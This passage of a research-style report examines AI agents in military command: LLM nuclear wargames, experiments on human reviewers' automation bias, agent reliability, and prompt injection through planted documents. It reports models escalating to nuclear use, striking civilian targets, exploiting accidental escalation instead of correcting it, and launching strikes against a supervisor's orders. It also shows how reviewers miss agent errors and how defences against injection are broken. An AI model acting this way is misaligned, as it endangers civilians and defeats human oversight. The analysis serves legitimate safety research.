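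In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the software sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate the confusion of war. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets". No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing badly.

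The rules of the game explain part of this. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Restraint against an aggressive opponent was therefore a losing strategy. Real leaders can also lose by holding back, but they have reasons for restraint that the rules did not reward, such as protecting their own citizens' lives. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither copy went beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them was slowly losing ground.

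GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back. With a time limit, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Payne suggests that safety training gives a model a high threshold for escalation, which the certainty of defeat can overcome. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, including one about fear of a first strike and one about a regime's survival, so the games can't isolate the effect of the deadline. The result is still a good reason to test any crisis adviser with and without a time limit, since GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious if tested only in the open-ended scenarios.

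### Choosing targets and answering questions

Most of these games measure how far a model escalates more closely than whom it attacks. In October 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examined the choice of targets in 90 simulated conflicts in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all broke the law of armed conflict by choosing some civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value of their chosen strikes rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of only the first few turns would therefore have made them look safer than they were.

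These were off-the-shelf models, and a military supplier would presumably add instructions and filters. Ordinary software could block an attack on anything listed as a hospital, but it could not easily do so if the agent had labelled the hospital a command post.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses single questions instead of a game. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, with versions that vary the country the model is advising and some of the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Four of the seven authors work for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor. In its announcement, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on 3 December, Scale AI opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

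A model's caution on one nuclear question does not reliably predict its answers on another. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, the models answered no at least 99% of the time. Most of them supported arms control much less consistently, and two declined to cooperate with it in about 70% of their answers.

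The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model gave both a nuclear and a non-nuclear answer. An officer who asks only once would not see that variation. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't guarantee caution.

The country a model advised affected its choices more than the wording did. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. For example, a quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

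Doctrine is a less plausible explanation for the results of a small informal test of models from late 2026. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked them whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck 27 times out of 32 when the other side's civilians were Chinese or Iranian, 13 times when they were French, and never when they were American. It struck in none of 12 runs when told to lead China against the United States, but in ten when the names were swapped. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show the pattern. This is a single scenario on a personal website, but if the result holds, an agency that replaced one of these models with the other would change how its adviser weighs civilian lives by nationality, probably without knowing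 it.

### The same model in three set-ups

Another experiment, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), makes launching as attractive as possible. A model advises a nuclear power in the last round of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch wins at once, and the other side can't retaliate. The prompt doesn't mention civilians and says that the leadership expects to win.

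GPT-5.2 took part in this experiment, in Payne's games and in the benchmark, so its results can be compared.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one question from a list of five options | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis | Tactical weapons in 64% of games; never chose all-out war |
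| Touchent | Make the last move of a game that a launch wins | 93% to 100% of runs |

Rates per game and per question aren't directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to launch and a question only one. Even so, the range is too wide to quote a single rate at which a model uses nuclear weapons. The rate depends on both the model and the set-up, and several parts of the set-up have large effects.

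The clearest candidate explanation is the goal a model is given. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed neighbours with an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear. League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran the game only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goal or the free-form moves explain why their results differ from Payne's.

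The games that stayed restrained are less reassuring than they look, because military staffs seldom work without an objective. An order to settle a dispute on favourable terms is close to what a real commander might write. If goals drive the escalation, ordinary use will create the conditions for it.

Language can also affect whether a model launches. In Touchent's experiment, when the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs with an English prompt and 17% with a Japanese one. In another version, Claude's side was already certain to win, so a launch gained it nothing. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of those runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences of launching, which the prompt did not. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language,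 so changing the language would be a poor safeguard.

Users can also ask for restraint directly. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model trained only lightly to avoid harm. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score by 48%. The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear use, though the ordinary prompt had produced only about six nuclear actions in ten games.

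These measures are easy to apply and worth using. But Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that conceded everything would have scored well. A low temperature also makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good. And the opponent may be running an agent instructed to do the opposite.

### Why the models escalate

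Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to the texts they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to stop a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings, which are absent from the training data.

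This explanation plausibly accounts for a general lean towards threats, and it fits the benchmark, where threats far outnumbered strikes. It can't explain why GPT-5.2 launches almost every time in one study and almost never in another, since the model learned from the same texts in both. League and Dawson suggest running one fixed version of a model a few hundred times, varying only the goal and the form of the moves. That would cost little compared with what armed forces are spending on agents, and it would help settle whether a buyer should worry more about the model or the orders it gets.

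### Playing a part

No one dies in these games, and the models may in effect be writing a story about a nuclear crisis. Some set-ups encourage this. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates leave out those refusals, which are a kind of restraint. Models may also repeat what they have read. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier.

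Human players also know that they are in a game, and armed forces still learn from watching them. But researchers can question human players afterwards and compare their behaviour with what leaders did in past crises. Panda and Reddie therefore argue that games between models are evidence about models and provide little evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war. They are right, but this limit does not matter to anyone considering delegating work to a model, who needs to know how the model behaves. However, it is unclear whether the model would behave the same way in a real headquarters, where the prompts, tools and documents would all be different.

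An agent's real job would also differ from the model's role in these games. Most governments with nuclear weapons have said that people will keep control of their use, and the agents now in development mainly sort reports and draft options. The games exaggerate a model's power by giving it a whole country to run, and they mostly leave out the work in which an agent's influence is hardest to see. The port agent, which left a radar image out of its report, may do more to start a war than an agent that recommends a strike to a sceptical general. A more useful game would give models small tasks from a crisis, such as writing a summary or ranking options, and measure how often the result pushed the reader towards force.

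A 2025 study of 12 models found that they sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). An AI adviser with no access to weapons could not launch a strike, but a tendency to override orders would be a problem in any role, such as controlling a surveillance drone.

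Matlin (2026) sensibly argues in *Position* that these games can stress-test an agent by exposing failures, but that a good result does not show the agent is safe. One reason is that a small number of runs can miss a failure. A model that launches in 5% of games would still complete 30 games without launching about one time in five (0.95^30). Another is that a language model often acts as referee, deciding what happens as well as what the players attempt, and a referee that describes every setback as a humiliation could by itself push the players towards war. Matlin therefore opposes using such games to inform plans or policy unless someone has made an auditable case that they are safe for that purpose.

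### When both sides speed up

Strategists worry most about speed, which would be a problem even if the agents gave good advice. Suppose country A's agent mistakes country B's military exercise for a mobilisation and recommends dispersing missile launchers as a precaution. An officer agrees. B's agent detects the launchers leaving their bases and recommends a higher state of alert. A's agent detects the alert, which seems to confirm that B was preparing for war all along. Each recommendation is reasonable given the evidence, but after the first step the evidence results from the original mistake.

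People make this mistake without AI agents too, but agents allow more rounds of responses before somebody corrects it. Suppose that leaders need three hours to find out that the alarm was false, reach the other side and convince it. In that time, a human staff that takes two hours per response can respond once, while agents and hurried officers who take ten minutes can respond 18 times. Someone in the chain may still doubt the alarm, as a Soviet duty officer did with a missile warning in 1983, but would have less time to act on the doubt. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis, so they may have more reports to read and less time to read them.

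Agents could also find mistakes faster. An agent that compared the first report with satellite images and published notices of exercises might identify the false alarm in five minutes, before anyone had moved a launcher. Faster staff work could also give leaders more time to think, if they chose to take it. Elbaum and Panter, who favour using language models in this work, concede that speed can be a weakness because leaders sometimes need to slow a crisis down until tempers cool.

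The danger in a crisis depends on how long a government takes to respond compared with how long it takes to correct an error. AI agents shorten both, but probably shorten the response more. A government can prepare a response alone, but correcting an error often requires persuading an adversary who has reasons to suspect a trick. Better information can also increase the danger. An agent that locates all of an enemy's launchers removes some uncertainty, but it also makes a first strike more tempting and gives the enemy a reason to fire before losing them.

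Payne's games include something close to a false alarm. The software sometimes made a move more extreme than a model had intended, and only that model learned that it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. In several cases, the models planned to exploit the misunderstanding rather than clear it up, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more reckless than they were. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, whether deliberate or accidental.

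That is some evidence that models handle misread signals badly, but it isn't evidence about speed. The games have no time limits, so a turn lasts as long as the players need and a correction never arrives late. A better test would plant a false alarm, deliver the correction after two exchanges in some games and after 20 in others, and compare how far each crisis had escalated by then and whether the players believed the correction. Human teams could play the same scenario at their own pace, which would show how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from the models.

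## Experiments on the people who supervise

A false alarm does harm only if someone acts on it, so the harm depends largely on the officers who read what agents write. Governments usually promise that a person will review an agent's work before anything irreversible happens. Psychologists have tested people in similar jobs since the 1990s, first students and pilots who used automated cockpit aids, and later doctors, soldiers and people who supervise coding agents. Some experiments found that people follow a machine's bad advice most of the time, while others found that people are slow to accept a machine's advice. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the task.

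### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert. The officer makes an error of commission by alerting the strike cell because the port agent wrongly reported that launchers had left. If the launchers leave through the unwatched south gate and the officer never thinks to ask about it, that is an error of omission.

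The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are a common military example of too much trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of too little. Its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the paper describes as a correct identification by the ship's computer. A good experiment has to measure both mistakes, because a supervisor who rejects all advice would never act on bad advice but would also reject good advice.

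### Students, pilots and doctors

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. A hundred events during the flights required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

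Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

These students underrated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed its mistakes. They still did better overall than students without it, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events against 84. An AI agent could likewise improve a headquarters' average results while making its staff worse at noticing the agent's mistakes.

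Professional pilots make these errors too. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots describing their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" cues they expected but that had never appeared. An investigator who asks an officer "did you check the radar?" may therefore get a sincere but false answer.

Medical studies have found effects of similar size. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students near the end of their training prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients. Correct software alerts reduced the number of prescribing errors the students overlooked by 38% to 47%, while incorrect software increased it by about 25% to 33%. The students accepted 52% to 66% of false alerts.

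Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A product with that many errors would probably not stay in use for long, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a hospital.

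### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. The participants came from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, with 1,000 from each. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. Participants gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described that source as extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

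People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while people who know more understand its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make some officers rely on AI more. The evidence about people who know a lot is weak, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

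Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on a machine than of whether they rely on it too much.

### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could see the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison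 group. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against 52%, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers controlled for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, a figure that is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets, each with five easy rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, would have received AI advice about 524 times, and the analysis includes 516 rounds. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a right answer in one of those rounds would count as having rejected good advice.

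The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a similar claim in a vendor's brochure might have the same effect.

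Australian cadets appeared to ignore AI altogether. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 trainee officers control a simulated remote gun and decide whether to shoot a person in each of 12 short videos. Some videos had labels imitating those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one set of videos, the cadets made the wrong decision more often when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle, which means they fired at people who posed no threat. Correct labels didn't measurably reduce these mistakes. The researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, so the cadets may have disregarded them all. With only 81 participants, the study could also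 have missed a moderate effect.

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. According to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but that this is a single study with clear limitations.

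That finding is about which source soldiers prefer, and soldiers who prefer humans can still approve too many of a machine's mistakes. If, for example, they approved 80% of the wrong strikes proposed by officers and 70% of those proposed by software, they would show aversion to the software while letting most of its errors through. One of Schneier's readers also wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

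Even so, the military results are more encouraging than those from students and radiologists. Training and the task may each explain part of this. The cadets in both countries could see the aircraft or the person themselves, and the Americans had to commit to an answer before receiving any advice. An officer reading an agent's report usually gets the advice first and may never see the raw data. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not detect errors of omission, and the Australian and Israeli experiments concerned labels and recommendations that people could see. The port agent's most serious fault was leaving out a radar image, and these studies provide little evidence of how many officers would notice that.

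### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary wartime uses of AI, with randomly varied features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. When expected civilian deaths were highest, it was 0.47. International regulation raised trust, but whether rivals such as China had adopted the same technology made no significant difference. This is some evidence that competition alone does not make officers willing to rely on AI.

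The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a wrong report, but less so if another officer orders a strike because of it. A survey also can't show what the officers would do when using an AI system. The students in Skitka's experiment had a low opinion of their automated aid but still followed its wrong instructions.

### People who review agents

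An agent's work is harder to check than a single recommendation because a mistake may lie in any of dozens of steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at the finished output, and that people need to supervise while the agent works. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow an agent closely enough to do this.

Experiments suggest that people can supervise actively and still miss an important error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed. A log showing that an officer opened files before giving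 approval is therefore poor evidence that the officer checked the work properly, and so is the officer's own assurance.

Better displays have helped only to a limited extent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who used a standard record of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence could do harm if it leads people to stop checking too soon.

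### A thousand recommendations in a day

Suppose agents produce 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, roughly the number of targets that American forces reportedly struck in one day of the Iran war. Working all 24 hours, one reviewer would have about 86 seconds for each recommendation (86,400 ÷ 1,000), and ten reviewers sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. If each person worked an eight-hour shift instead, one reviewer would have about 29 seconds and ten would have just under five minutes.

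Suppose also that 5% of the recommendations are wrong and that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. Both rates are invented. Reviewers would catch 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and approve the other 20. In general, the number of wrong recommendations that reviewers approve is 1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *e* is the agents' error rate and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The table shows how this number changes with the two rates.

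| Agents' error rate | Reviewers catch 20% | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 pass | 4 pass | 1 passes |
| 5% | 40 pass | 20 pass | 5 pass |
| 10% | 80 pass | 40 pass | 10 pass |

The experiments don't narrow this range much. If reviewers followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, they would approve about 33 of the 50 errors, and at the West Point cadets' rate they would approve about four. Neither group was reviewing target lists, and nobody knows how quickly the share of errors caught falls as the time for each recommendation drops from 14 minutes to 29 seconds.

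Reviewers can also achieve a good catch rate by rejecting many recommendations indiscriminately. A reviewer who rejected 60% of the list at random would, on average, catch 30 of the 50 errors but also reject 570 of the 950 correct recommendations. An armed force therefore needs to record how many wrong recommendations and how many correct ones its reviewers reject.

The number of recommended targets can be a problem even when the recommendations are right. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything, and an AI system could remove that restraint.

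### What researchers have tried

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching participants about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because a trained person can learn to question an instruction on the screen but has nothing to question when an alert is missing. A standing checklist might prevent more omissions than a lecture on bias, for example by requiring an officer to ask which areas no sensor covered.

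Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. If two people each caught 60% of errors independently, only eight of the 50 errors would get past both, instead of the 20 that would get past one. Crew members, however, share a screen and may each assume that the other has checked. Two reviewers who worked separately, from different data, might do better, but that would take twice the staff.

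Telling people that they are accountable has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. A general warning that the commander will answer for any mistake is probably too vague to change how someone reads a screen.

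Explanations seem better at overcoming distrust than at exposing errors. When the Israeli soldiers were given more information, they became as willing to approve strikes proposed by software as strikes proposed by officers, which is an improvement only if the software is right. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose manoeuvres with the help of an automated adviser. Those who received an explanation of its advice followed 60.6% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the explanation helped people reject wrong advice.

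Forced delay is often proposed but has rarely been tested. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) recommends enforced review cycles, and checkpoints that require a person's approval when a crisis reaches set thresholds, but it reports no experiment. A delay would help an officer who can use the time to open the radar image, but if the agent has left the image out, the officer will only spend longer rereading the same report.

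Planting known errors in a target list would measure how many of them reviewers catch, and might also help reviewers catch more. Airport security does something similar when it adds fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so planted errors could keep reviewers from getting used to an aid that is always right. On a live target list, however, someone must remove every planted error before anyone acts on the list. It would be safer to plant the errors in exercises, or in a copy of the list that cannot reach the strike cell.

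The West Point design also suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This would take time and require access to the raw data, so it would suit a sample of important cases better than all 1,000. Nobody has shown that it would reduce errors in a headquarters.

### Longer shifts and rarer errors

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Volunteers in these studies are in no danger, and their work is short. Skitka's flights lasted just over an hour in total, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised a web agent by watching a playback of its work and skipping ahead if they disagreed. These studies can identify a cause because the researchers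 change one thing at a time, but the percentages may not apply to an officer six hours into a night shift.

Errors are also much more common in these experiments than a buyer would accept from a finished system. Half the AI's suggestions in the aircraft task were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 in the mammogram study. A reviewer who sees one wrong report in 500 has far less reason to stay alert, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that they would miss a larger share of errors.

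An armed force could test how often officers catch an agent's errors by planting errors in only 1% of its reports and having officers review the reports over several eight-hour shifts. Half of the errors would be omissions, such as a missing radar image. Some officers would have 30 seconds per report and others five minutes. At 30 seconds each, an officer would read 960 reports in a shift, and only about ten would have planted errors, so the test would need dozens of officers to measure the catch rate reliably.

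## Tests of the agents: errors, hijacking and unauthorised actions

The number of errors that reach a commander depends on the agents as much as on their reviewers. The last section's examples used guessed error rates, but researchers have measured how often real agents fail, though mostly on civilian tasks. An agent can fail by making a mistake, obeying an outsider, or doing something nobody authorised.

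### Mistakes over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task (0.99^100), if the steps are independent and no errors are repaired. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Real agents do better or worse than this formula predicts. An agent that gets 99% of steps right, but catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, does as well as one that gets 99.9% right first time. Mistakes also cluster. If an agent misreads its order in one task out of ten and gets a tenth of that task's steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine, it still averages 99% per step. It succeeds in about 90% of tasks, though, instead of the 37% the formula predicts.

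One mistake can also lead to others. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that an early mistake can change both the path an agent takes and the result. If the port agent records a decoy as a launcher at 02:10, it will compare every later image with a wrong count. The average success rate per step is therefore a poor guide to performance on a long task, and a buyer has to run the whole task many times.

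In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

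They score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability here is an average of consistency, robustness to disturbances, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Newer agents fail less often than older ones, but it is still hard to predict which run will fail.

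When a vendor quotes a success rate, it matters whether the agent succeeded at least once in several runs or in every run. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each run, a programmer who can pick the best of five drafts has a 99.97% chance of getting at least one good draft, but an officer who needs a correct report five nights in a row has only a 33% chance of getting all five.

Most of the agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, which is a problem for a headquarters where officers phrase orders differently. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The port agent could see different things if it steered the drone before reading the radio traffic rather than after.

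Recent models' stated confidence has moved closer to their actual success rate. On the general tasks, however, it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before, and in some recent models it does so less well. An agent that is 80% sure of every report and right about 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but an officer with 29 seconds per report can't use its confidence to decide which ones to check.

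Newer models broke rules less often, and most violations were not severe. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. Rabanser and colleagues leave these violations out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. They also warn that an agent which succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. The distinction is fair, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that a human check makes up for less of the unreliability than buyers may hope.

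The study covers only two sets of civilian tasks, which is a narrow basis for judging military agents, and developers have since released newer models. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, which anyone deploying a military agent has to expect.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. It exploits a weakness that ordinary software can avoid. A well-written database program keeps commands separate from data, so a customer's surname that looks like a command does no harm. A language model has no such firm boundary. Training makes it more likely to follow its operator's instructions and to treat a web page only as information, but does not guarantee that it will.

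Richard and colleagues note that checking the format of incoming material doesn't solve the problem, because a malicious sentence can be well formed. A successful attack might make the agent leak a file, send a command to another system, or just leave something out of a summary. If the agent saves the malicious instruction to its memory or repeats it to a sub-agent, the effect can continue after the agent has finished processing the document.

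Published success rates for attacks on agents vary greatly with the task and the number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, but nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

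Anthropic published hijacking rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. When the model worked as a coding agent, none of 200 hijacking attempts succeeded. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time, and an attacker who could try 200 times succeeded about 79% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 79% figure to 57%. A low rate in one kind of work therefore does not guarantee a low rate in another, even for the same model.

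Defences also tend to do best in their inventors' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each defence as a foreign intelligence service would. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the inventors of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

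An intelligence agency can't limit its AI agents to sources it trusts, as an ordinary company can, because its work consists of reading material from adversaries, such as intercepted messages, captured documents, seized phones and posts on a militia's website. An adversary can also plant as many documents as it likes. If each one has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent, and the chances are independent, 100 documents have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the failed attempts do the adversary almost no harm.

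Such an adversary may get less feedback than attackers in a competition, who see what each attempt does and can improve on it. A foreign service that plants text in its own radio traffic may never learn whether an American agent read it. But the Pentagon's portal offers commercial models that anyone can rent, so the service can practise on something close to the real target. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that work on one model often work on others.

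The most dependable protection is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. One agent, with no tools and no access to other systems, could read the intercepts and fill in a form with a place, a time and a number of vehicles. A separate agent would steer the drone and see only the form. The port agent did both jobs, so a planted message could have influenced where it looked as well as what it reported. Splitting the work would lose some of the nuance in the intercepts. It would also protect less well against false information than against planted instructions, because a false number of vehicles would still get through, as it would with a human reader.

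### Models that broke into real companies

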